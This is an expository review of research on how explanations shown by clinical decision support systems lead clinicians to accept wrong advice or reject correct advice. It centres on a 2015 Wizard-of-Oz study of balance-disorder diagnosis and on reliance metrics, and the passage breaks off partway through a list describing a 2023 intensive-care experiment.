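# How explanations in clinical decision support lead clinicians to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice

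## What clinical decision support explains, and how reliance on it goes wrong

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that uses a patient's data to suggest diagnoses or treatments to clinicians, or to give them warnings. Many systems also show an explanation, which is anything on the screen that indicates why the software produced its advice or how certain the result is. The clinician still makes the decision, and the explanation is supposed to help them judge whether to follow the advice in each case. Clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice and sometimes reject correct advice. Researchers disagree about how much explanations contribute to each of these errors and how to reduce them.

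Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace computer-based systems to the 1970s, when they were slow to use, poorly connected to other hospital software and often confined to universities. Experts wrote their knowledge into the software as IF-THEN rules, such as "if the patient takes a blood thinner and the doctor orders a drug that interacts with it, then show a warning." Such rules still run most systems, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a 2025 article on antibiotic use. Machine-learning systems instead find patterns in past patients' records. The newest systems use large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can summarise a chart or answer a doctor's question in ordinary prose. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* (2026) cites an American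 Medical Association figure that 81% of physicians used AI in practice in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, though the figure includes scheduling and note-writing tools. Formal approval lags well behind use. As of January 2026, only one language-model system for decisions about individual patients counted as a medical device in the European Union, according to *Blocking the Reflection* (2026).

### From patient data to a decision

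In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman had bowel surgery two days ago. A nurse enters a temperature of 38.6 °C and a pulse of 112 into the electronic record. The laboratory adds a blood lactate of 3.1 mmol/L, which is high and can be a sign of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

Sutton and colleagues divide a clinical decision support system into a base (the rules or trained model, plus the available data), an inference engine that applies the base to the patient, and a communication mechanism, usually a window in the electronic record. A rule-based system for sepsis checks whether the patient's temperature, pulse and lactate all exceed limits set by experts. A machine-learning system converts the same values, and perhaps a hundred others, into a probability of sepsis, say 82%. If that probability is above the hospital's threshold, a warning appears when the doctor next opens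 the chart, with a suggestion to take blood cultures and start antibiotics.

The doctor then has to decide whether to order the antibiotics or dismiss the warning. Pain and recent surgery also raise the pulse. The doctor may have seen the patient an hour ago, or never. There may also have been a dozen other warnings that morning. Sutton and colleagues describe how frequent trivial alerts lead clinicians to dismiss all alerts, including important ones, a problem called alert fatigue.

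### Kinds of explanation

The same warning could arrive with any of the following.

| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Confidence figure | "82% probability of sepsis" |
| List of facts used | Temperature 38.6 °C, pulse 112, lactate 3.1 mmol/L |
| Feature weights | A bar chart in which lactate adds 30 percentage points to the risk and pulse adds 12 |
| Heat map on an image | Red shading over the lower left lung on the chest X-ray |
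| Similar past cases | Three earlier surgical patients with matching results, two of whom had sepsis |
| Counterfactual | "With a lactate of 1.0 the probability would be 45%" |
| Written rationale | "Fever and raised lactate soon after bowel surgery suggest an abdominal infection" |
| Cited sources | A link to the passage on antibiotics in the hospital's sepsis guideline |

A rule-based system can display the rule it applied. For a complex machine-learning model, developers usually need a second algorithm to produce the explanation after training, an approach called post hoc explanation. SHAP divides a prediction among the patient's features, giving each a positive or negative share. LIME approximates the model's behaviour around one patient with a much simpler model and reports that model's weights. Grad-CAM produces heat maps from the internal workings of an image-reading network. All three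 can explain a single prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by showing that lactate is its strongest predictor across all patients.

The algorithm produces the content of an explanation, and the explanation interface, the part of the screen and workflow that presents it, controls what the doctor sees of it and when. The same SHAP values can be shown as a chart of forty bars, a sentence naming the top three features, or a panel that opens only on request, and they can appear before or after the doctor has formed an opinion. An explanation can mislead because its feature weights misdescribe the model, or because a doctor mistakes accurate weights for medical causes.

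*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies that tested explanations on people in clinical settings. Over 80% used post hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and their confidence in a diagnosis, but they often added mental effort and fit poorly with how clinicians reason. Higher trust is an ambiguous result because clinicians can trust a system more without using it better.

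### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. This distinction comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on aviation, shipping and factory work. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what people do. A doctor may trust a sepsis warning but have no time to act on it, or distrust it but order antibiotics anyway because overriding it means typing a justification.

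Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by recording decisions, and many studies measure only one. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found 45 studies of clinicians working with AI advice. Of these, 20 measured attitudes, 18 measured actions such as accepting a recommendation, and 33 measured performance. Only five measured all three, which makes it hard to explain why performance rose in one study and fell in another.

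Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described similar failures in automation generally, which they called misuse and disuse. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and in medicine false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ward patients have sepsis and that a warning catches 18 of them, but also appears for 10% of the 980 patients without it. Doctors will see 116 warnings, of which 98 will be false. A doctor who learns to dismiss the warnings will be right most of the time, but will miss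 the 18 patients with sepsis whom the system correctly flagged.

Lee and See say designers should aim for appropriate reliance, which depends partly on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust means trusting the system more than its capability warrants, and distrust means trusting it less. They separately define resolution as how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A doctor who trusts a 95% accurate system and a 60% accurate one about equally has poor resolution.

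A doctor whose trust in a system is well calibrated on average can still make bad decisions. If the system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the doctor accepts its advice 80% of the time at random, the doctor will accept 16 wrong recommendations and reject 16 correct ones. That is 32 errors, compared with 20 if the doctor had accepted everything. The doctor lacks discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice in a given case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people both to discriminate and to act on the result.

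### The early evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence, and it produces over-reliance. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is an early systematic review with a focus on health care. It includes 74 papers, many of them from aviation, selected from 13,821. In most, decision support improved performance overall, but the advice also introduced new errors. Time pressure, workload, task complexity, and the user's experience, trust and confidence affected how often these errors occurred. Possible remedies included training, changing where advice appears on the screen, and presenting information instead of a recommendation.

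Goddard's thesis pools four health care studies that compared people who received wrong computer output with people who worked without it. Three concerned electrocardiograms and one concerned nurses checking drug orders. The computer groups made the error in 231 of 427 opportunities and the control groups in 172 of 407 (about 42%), a pooled risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Because the control groups made the same error so often, a count of how often clinicians agree with wrong advice will include many errors they would have made without it.

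A cleaner measure is how often people abandon a correct answer after consulting the system. Across four studies, Goddard found that this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The 6% comes from *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999), an experiment with 216 doctors and senior medical students. Each worked through nine difficult cases, first alone and then with one of two 1990s systems that listed possible diagnoses in order. Before the consultation, participants listed the correct diagnosis in 764 cases. Afterwards, they dropped it in 117 of those cases and added it in 232 others, so the systems helped on balance. The 6% is a share of all cases. Among the 764 cases in which participants started with the correct diagnosis, they lost it in about 15%.

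Those systems are long obsolete, but wrong advice still reaches clinical notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. Physicians on the review panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. In 62% of encounters, the clinicians changed nothing in their notes after seeing the output. But here too the tool did good as well, since in 118 encounters the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version.

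### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the idea of a changed answer into a pair of measures. The participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. Cases in which the advice agrees with the first answer drop out, because nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the system or on themselves. The remaining cases yield two ratios:

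- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In an invented example, doctors look for fractures on X-rays using one of two interfaces, and the doctor's first answer disagrees with the advice 60 times with each interface.

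| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch | 16 | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 24 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct refusal | 14 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 6 | 12 |

With advice alone, RAIR is 40% (16/40) and RSR is 70% (14/20). Adding the explanation raises RAIR to 70% (28/40) and lowers RSR to 40% (8/20).

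The explanation made the doctors more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it. Without it, they switched in 40% of the cases where the advice was right and 30% of those where it was wrong. With it, they switched in 70% and 60% of those cases, so the gap stayed at 10 percentage points. The number of correct final answers still rose from 30 to 36, because the advice was right in two out of three disagreements. If it had been right in only one out of three and the doctors had behaved the same way, the explanation would have lowered the number from 36 to 30. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that doctors have become better at telling right advice from wrong, unless the study reports results for right and wrong advice separately.

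Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 lay people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was wrong half the time. Highlighting the words that had influenced the algorithm raised RAIR from 29.59% to 38.87%, right at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.87% to 69.45%, which was not significant. They took this as a sign that explanations can reduce under-reliance without a matching rise in over-reliance. That reading is reasonable, but reliance was poor to begin with, since people without explanations gave in to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. The two measures need to be read together, because someone who ignored every recommendation would score a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero.

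*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent experimental study, reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

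Inconsistent terminology can mislead anyone comparing studies. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists the different names that frameworks use when a person starts with a wrong answer and ignores correct advice. One framework calls this "under-reliance", another "incorrect self-reliance" and a third "detrimental self-reliance". Some older work, including a 2015 study of balance disorders, calls it simply "self-reliance". In RSR, however, "self-reliance" means keeping a right answer despite wrong advice, so a report that an explanation "increased self-reliance" can describe either a harm or a benefit.

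## The 2015 study of balance disorders and the claim drawn from it

The 2015 study of balance disorders used the term "self-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. In 2020 Mohammad Naiseh, then a doctoral student at Bournemouth University, cited the study to support the claim that doctors may accept wrong advice when designers overlook human factors and user experience. Human factors is the study of how people's abilities, limits and working conditions affect their use of a system. User experience (UX) design means developing a product through research and testing with the people who will use it. The study found that clinicians accepted a good deal of wrong advice, but it examined the narrower question of what happens when an explanation contains more or less information.

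### How the study worked

In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) observed primary care clinicians using a prototype to diagnose invented patients. The study was part of EMBalance, a European project to build a decision support system for dizziness and balance problems. The participants averaged 6.5 years' experience and had no specialist knowledge of these disorders, which made them typical of the system's intended users.

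Each session lasted about an hour and a half and covered eight patient descriptions, or vignettes. The researchers printed each fact about a patient on a separate piece of paper and handed the papers over gradually, the way facts emerge in a consultation. The participant typed the history, symptoms and examination results into the prototype, received a diagnosis, and accepted or rejected it while thinking aloud. A hidden researcher controlled the prototype instead of an algorithm, an arrangement known as a "Wizard of Oz" study. The team had made up the diagnoses and explanations. Participants knew only that the system had a database and might sometimes be wrong.

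The prototype was wrong in four of the eight vignettes. The researchers chose wrong diagnoses that shared some symptoms or test results with the right one, so that the errors weren't obvious. One patient was a 22-year-old student who drank 65 units of alcohol a week and had recent falls, tinnitus and vomiting. The prototype suggested a vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance, with 81% certainty.

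Every diagnosis came with two explanations. One was a certainty percentage, which the researchers randomly set either below 30% or above 75%. Two of the four high-certainty diagnoses and two of the four low-certainty ones were wrong, so the percentage did not indicate whether a diagnosis was right. The other explanation was a list of the facts behind the diagnosis. Four participants used a comprehensive version that listed history, symptoms and examination results, and three used a selective version that listed only examination results. For the student, the selective list could include her small steps in the walking test but not her drinking, falls or vomiting.

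### What the clinicians accepted and rejected

The participants made 52 decisions between them. The paper's results for each person give the following totals.

| Decision | Comprehensive list | Selective list |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct suggestion | 12 of 13 (92%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Rejected a correct suggestion (under-reliance) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Accepted a wrong suggestion (over-reliance) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
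| Rejected a wrong suggestion | 4 of 15 (27%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| All right decisions | 16 of 28 (57%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

Bussone and colleagues concluded that the fuller list promoted over-reliance and the shorter one promoted what they called self-reliance. The rates are consistent with that conclusion, but the two groups were right about equally often. (According to the paper's text, over half of the decisions in both groups were wrong, but its table gives 43% and 42%.) Participants accepted correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, by 19 percentage points with the fuller list and 17 with the shorter one. The extra facts made participants more willing to accept a diagnosis but barely changed how well they distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones.

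Accuracy stayed level because half the suggestions were wrong. If 90% had been correct and participants had accepted right and wrong suggestions at the same rates as before, 86% of decisions would have been right with the full list and 72% with the short list. As in the earlier X-ray example, the result depends on how accurate the advice is. The full list looks dangerous in a test with many errors, but it would be the better choice overall if 90% of suggestions were correct, although its users would still miss more of the errors.

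Larger and more recent work has found a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). For clinicians specifically, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight they give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

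The certainty percentage seemed to matter little. Participants accepted 21 of 26 high-certainty suggestions (81%) and 18 of 26 low-certainty ones (69%), which Bussone and colleagues called a slight effect. But this 12-point gap is not much smaller than the 15-point gap in overall acceptance between the two lists (82% and 67%), so the difference between the lists is hardly firm either. The result also doesn't show that clinicians would ignore a meaningful certainty figure, because the one in this study was deliberately meaningless.

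### Why the full list persuaded and the short list put people off

Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 before and after using it. Trust rose for three of the four people with the full list and for one of the three with the short list.

One participant took the full list as proof that the system was matching the patient's details with current medical knowledge. Another thought the system had picked out the features that mattered most for the diagnosis. A third felt that it reasoned as doctors do. All three were mistaken, because no reasoning produced the list. It only repeated facts that the participants had just typed in, but it made the diagnosis look carefully thought out. One participant said, "The system knows more than me," and went on to accept three of the four wrong suggestions.

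The most sceptical person in this group complained that the list "just tells me what I know already" and accepted only one of four wrong suggestions. One person's response is weak evidence, but the complaint describes the explanation's weakness precisely. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a similar problem with long written explanations, which people tend to believe when they sound plausible, without checking their accuracy or logic.

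Because the short list showed only examination results, participants made a different false inference, that the system had ignored the history and symptoms. One participant said they relied mainly on the patient's story, so a list of examinations lowered their confidence in the diagnosis. Another concluded that the system did not reason the way they did. In both groups, participants treated the display as a record of what the system had considered.

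The same inference has occurred in real consultations. In *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care* (2025), Morton, Santillo and colleagues interviewed British clinicians about a tool that recommends asthma treatment partly on the basis of a breath test for airway inflammation. Its recommendations were deliberately brief. One asthma nurse set aside a suggestion to address other causes of the symptoms, reading it as generic advice that ignored the breath test, although the algorithm had used the result. In response, the developers added an explanation of how the tool reached each recommendation.

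This example helps with an ambiguity in the 2015 design. The selective list was shorter than the comprehensive one, but it also left out a kind of information that clinicians consider essential, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the omission. A list of three well-chosen facts from the history, symptoms and examination might not have deterred any clinicians.

### The four kinds of information participants asked for

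Neither list gave the participants what they wanted. Their comments, taken across both groups, contained four requests.

- **What the certainty figure means.** Four participants did not understand the percentage. Faced with a diagnosis of Ménière's disease at 19%, one asked whether that was the chance of its being correct. Participants also wanted to know where the number came from and how likely the other possible diagnoses were.
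- **A description of the disease.** Four participants wanted its usual symptoms and risk factors, or a sketch of a typical case, so that they could compare it with the patient in front of them.
- **Fuller reasons.** These included signs that counted against the diagnosis, the biological link between a finding and the disease, and the weight that the system gave to each fact.
- **A differential diagnosis.** This is the set of alternative diseases that a doctor tries to rule out. Participants wanted to see one for about a quarter of the suggestions, often when they were unsure themselves.

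Several of these would give clinicians a reason to reject the advice, which the original lists did not. A list of matching facts can only support a diagnosis, and many diseases share the same symptoms. If the screen also showed a test result that didn't fit, or a second disease that fitted better, the clinician would have grounds to question the diagnosis. The weights are less obviously helpful, because they describe how the system works and may reveal little about whether it is right about this patient.

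But Bussone and colleagues did not build any of these four features, so participants asked for them without trying them. Researchers have since tested differential diagnoses as explanations. Bussone and colleagues also warned that explanations closer to clinicians' own reasoning could increase over-reliance.

Clinicians interviewed in later studies also wanted explanations, but how much information to give remained unresolved. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians again favoured explanations that fitted their own mental model. Some doctors interviewed for *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) wanted more information, while others feared that too much would overload them or discourage them from using the tool. One suggestion was to give less experienced doctors more detail, but the inexperienced participants in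 the 2015 study were the ones whom extra detail seemed to persuade.

The finished EMBalance system did offer something close to a differential diagnosis. It listed possible disorders with a high, medium or low probability, and the doctor could choose one or more of them or enter another. Bamiou, Kikidis and colleagues (2021) tested it in a randomised trial with 194 patients in four countries, reported in *Diagnostic accuracy and usability of the EMBalance decision support system*. Non-specialist doctors agreed with the expert's diagnosis in 54% of cases with the system and 41.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

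The system's high- and medium-probability suggestions included the expert's diagnosis in 63% of cases. Bamiou and colleagues suggest that doctors didn't always adopt good suggestions, which would be under-reliance. However, counting two ranks of suggestions also gives the system more chances to match the expert. The trial compared the whole system with no system, so its results don't isolate the effect of the ranked list.

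### How much weight the study can bear

Bussone and colleagues called their study exploratory and ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small. The paper doesn't make clear whether there were seven or eight participants. They describe seven primary care practitioners and one nurse practitioner, but then count five men and two women, and their results table has seven rows.

One of those seven people completed only four vignettes, three of which had wrong suggestions, and accepted all of them. Without this participant, the full-list group accepted 8 of 12 wrong suggestions and the short-list group 7 of 12, so the evidence that fuller explanations cause over-reliance is a difference of one decision.

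Individuals differed much more than the groups did. Within each group, acceptance of wrong suggestions ranged from 25% to 100%. One person in each group accepted all eight suggestions, and another in each group accepted three of the four correct suggestions and one of the four wrong ones. These two pairs had identical results despite seeing different lists, so the difference between the groups comes entirely from the remaining three participants. Differences in how readily people defer to a computer could easily account for a 15-point gap between a group of four and a group of three.

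The study also had no participants working without the system, and its results do not include the diagnosis each person favoured before seeing the advice. Some of the 18 acceptances of wrong suggestions may therefore be mistakes that these non-specialists would have made anyway, as the control groups in Goddard's pooled studies often did. The missing initial diagnoses also make it impossible to calculate RAIR or RSR from the published results.

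The study also had no participants who used the prototype without an explanation. Bussone and colleagues argued that removing explanations might make under-reliance worse, but they extrapolated this from the short list. Other evidence gives some support to their preference for keeping explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites an experiment in which clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than those who saw none. The review also notes that over-reliance sometimes occurred when explanations were highly reassuring.

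The participants' comments are the only evidence from the study that holds up. They show convincingly that a clinician can take a list of familiar facts as a sign of competence, and a list with gaps as a sign of neglect. With seven participants, the study is too small to show how often this changes a decision.

### How the result became a claim about design

Naiseh's 2020 paper, *Explainability design patterns in clinical decision support systems*, set out a plan for doctoral research on explanation interfaces. According to Naiseh, Bussone and colleagues had concluded that overlooking human factors and user experience in the design of explanations could lead medical professionals to over-trust a recommendation even when it is wrong. He added that explanations with too little information can lead users to reject suggestions. He cited his own literature review for this second claim, although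 the 2015 study had reported the same effect.

The paper then lists six risks that could arise "in the absence of user-centred approaches", meaning methods that involve the intended users in design. The list comes from the same review, *Explainable Recommendations in Intelligent Systems* (Naiseh, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). The last column of the table below compares each risk with what happened in the balance study.

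| Risk | Meaning | Evidence in the 2015 study |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | The explanation encourages the user to follow advice rashly | 11 of 15 wrong suggestions accepted with the full list |
| Under-trust | The explanation seems poor, or unsuited to the user's aims and situation | 3 of 12 correct suggestions rejected with the short list, and complaints about the missing history |
| Refusal | The user ignores the explanation because reading it seems pointless or because it conflicts with earlier beliefs | A complaint that the list repeated known facts |
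| Perceived loss of control | The user cannot question or explore a fixed explanation | None |
| Information overload | The explanation confuses the user or slows the decision | None; participants asked for more information |
| Suspicious motivation | The explanation looks like an attempt to manipulate the user | None |

Naiseh and colleagues drew these risks from 66 papers on many kinds of intelligent systems, including music recommenders and online advertising. Their review cites the balance study only under over-trust. They described the risks as likely to arise when designers overlook user experience. The six risks are a useful checklist of what can go wrong, but the review did not compare products designed with users against products designed without them, so it does not show the effects of leaving users out.

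The balance study is not evidence of such an effect either, because the same researchers made both versions of the prototype for the same kind of clinician, and the versions differed in how much they explained. To test Naiseh's claim, a study would need to compare two explanation interfaces for the same advice, one developed with clinicians and one without, and count how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations with each.

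Naiseh's reading still has some support. Bussone and colleagues wrote that designers must choose how much to explain, when and in what form, and that only extensive evaluation with users could produce good guidelines. An early trial with a few doctors would probably have revealed that the percentage confused some of them. The comments make it reasonable to infer that user research would improve an explanation, but much less reasonable to infer that it would reduce over-reliance. The participant who said that the system followed the same decision-making as doctors was using the full list and accepted every wrong suggestion. An interface that matches clinicians' reasoning more closely could make wrong advice more convincing.

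Recent work gives mixed support for involving users in design. Morton and colleagues developed their asthma tool in regular consultation with its intended users, but one of them still misread a recommendation. Interviews revealed the problem and led to a fix, which supports involving users, but the study did not measure whether clinicians made better decisions afterwards. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) evaluated a prototype that experts had helped to design. Users welcomed its explanations and spent more time looking at them, but less time looking at the shift plan on which the decision depended. Their acceptance of the advice did not change significantly. The paper interprets this as a sign that the explanation reassured people instead of giving them evidence to check. Scheduling is very different from diagnosis, and the experiment had no version designed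 without experts, but it does show that involving users does not guarantee careful reading.

Naiseh himself soon drew a more cautious conclusion from the balance study. His thesis, *C-XAI* (Naiseh, 2021), which included think-aloud and co-design studies, cites it as evidence that people can receive explanations and still fail to calibrate their trust. The thesis also argues that existing user-centred methods do not suit trust calibration, because they concentrate on matters such as ease of use, content and format. An interface meant to calibrate trust may have to interrupt clinicians to make them look at the explanation, whereas designers of ordinary software try to avoid interrupting users.

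## The view that explanations persuade more than they inform

The balance study used made-up explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that the explanations of real algorithms also fail to show whether advice deserves trust. They thought explanations could help describe how a model behaves in general, but could not help a doctor decide whether to believe a recommendation about a particular patient, and so should not substitute for rigorous testing. If they are right, a hospital that relies on explanations to help doctors catch errors is much less protected than its managers believe.

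### Why a clinician may be unable to check an explanation

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a post hoc explanation simple enough for most users must misrepresent a complex model to some extent, because matching the model would take more detail than they could follow. They add that explanations tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary, where a small change in the data would flip its answer. Doctors most need help with these unclear cases.

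Even a perfectly accurate explanation may not reveal a mistake. Suppose two patients have the same temperature, pulse and lactate as the woman in the earlier sepsis example, but only one of them has sepsis. If the system uses only those values, it will give both patients an 82% probability and the same bar chart, which will look as convincing for the patient without sepsis as for the one with it.

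The clinician then has to interpret the explanation. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), who defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that this is difficult with medical images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor recognises a kidney but cannot tell whether the model responded to the organ or to something else in the same place. Afroogh and colleagues describe a human tendency to choose the favourable interpretation and assume that the model used whatever the doctor would have used. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues (2021) called the result "ersatz understanding", meaning a false impression of understanding the model better.

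Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem is much smaller for health records, where each item has a clear meaning. A doctor who sees that a prediction rests on a patient's weight and blood sugar can consider whether that makes sense. In the sepsis example, the bar chart might show that the warning depends heavily on the woman's pulse. A doctor who knows she is in severe pain would have good reason to discount the warning. The explanation is useful because the doctor has information that the system lacks. So the argument against explanations shows that they can expose an error only when the clinician has outside knowledge and takes the trouble to use it.

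### Explanations as a sign of competence

The view also depends on the psychological claim that people trust advice more just because it comes with a reason. If people ignored uninformative explanations, those explanations would do little harm.

The claim goes back to a 1978 study of "placebic" information by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. Placebic information is a reason with no real content, such as "because I have to make copies" when asking to use a photocopier. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people accepted less informative excuses for small inconveniences, and the psychologists proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software in *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems* and found similar levels of trust with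 empty and genuine explanations. A busy clinician might react the same way, since checking an explanation takes much longer than noticing it.

Seeing how a model works may also make people less watchful. In a 2020 talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi described an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see the model's formula.

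Explanations do not always increase trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation to a classifier with 97% accuracy lowered people's trust in it, and none of the explanations tested made them trust a classifier with 3% accuracy. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), an evaluation of software agents that act on programmed beliefs and goals, also found that full explanations lowered trust compared with none. The paper suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complex. Neither experiment concerned medicine. In both, explanations lowered people's trust in a system that deserved it, so they neither persuaded people nor helped them judge the system's reliability.

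### Step-by-step reasoning from language models

Language models can give a fluent reason for almost any answer. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought. These steps let the model do more computation and often improve its accuracy, but they may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Users often see only a summary of the steps, or a label such as "analysing".

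*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes how this display could lead clinicians to defer to a system. Phrases about reconsidering the evidence resemble human deliberation, which encourages readers to think the system can reason. They will defer to it only if they also believe it is more expert than they are, which is easier to believe because computers are commonly seen as precise and objective. The system's advice may then replace the clinician's own judgement instead of adding to it. The paper cites an earlier study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

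Clinicians may also generalise too much from one success. A system that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may perform badly on rarer diseases, but a clinician who thinks it understands what it is doing may expect broad diagnostic skill. The paper recommends keeping chain-of-thought as an internal technique and discouraging people from asking models to justify their answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) is just as critical. It calls such justifications "exoplanations" and argues that presenting them as real explanations is a dark pattern, a design that misleads users.

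*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* is a conceptual argument with no experiment of its own. It acknowledges that deference varies, citing dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did.

Written reasoning can also be useful even if it doesn't match the model's computation. If the text describes a patient as having no penicillin allergy but the chart lists one, the clinician has found an error. The advice may still be correct, however. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news reliability in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave an incorrect rationale for a correct rating. A clinician who rejected every recommendation with a faulty reason would therefore reject some correct ones.

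### Three experiments with clinicians

Three experiments from 2021 and 2023 compared clinicians' decisions with and without explanations. All three used algorithms older than today's language models.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five scenarios without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation. Four of the recommendations were wrong, including one for venlafaxine in a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure. The researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model so that participants wouldn't form a general impression of how accurate the advice was.

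The recommendations came with no explanation, an empty explanation stating only that they were "based on patients' ICD-9 codes" (standard diagnosis codes), a list of four features of the patient's history, or experts' rules of thumb for and against particular drugs. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and the following scores with it.

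| Display | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the advice was wrong, only the list of features produced a score significantly below 0.357. Jacobs and colleagues took this as a sign that explanations can worsen over-reliance. The evidence is weak, because wrong advice without an explanation also lowered the score, to 0.298, and the four displays did not differ significantly from one another. The clear finding is that wrong advice did harm and no explanation reliably prevented it.

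The empty explanation directly tested the placebo idea on clinicians and had no detectable effect. Clinicians did not find the advice significantly more helpful with it, and it did not make wrong advice more damaging. When the advice was wrong, scores were best with the rules of thumb, perhaps because they included reasons against a drug, but this could easily be chance. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature list may have been persuasive because it was simple. In the balance study, the longer list seemed more persuasive, so the two studies do not consistently show how much detail is safe.

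Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied 86 intensive-care doctors. The doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. After four practice cases, each doctor had 12 cases under four conditions:

- the patient's data alone
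- the data plus the doses that other doctors had given similar patients
- the data plus a dose suggested by AI Clinician, a system that had learned from the records of 17,083 patients
- the same kind of suggestion with a list of five patient features as an explanation

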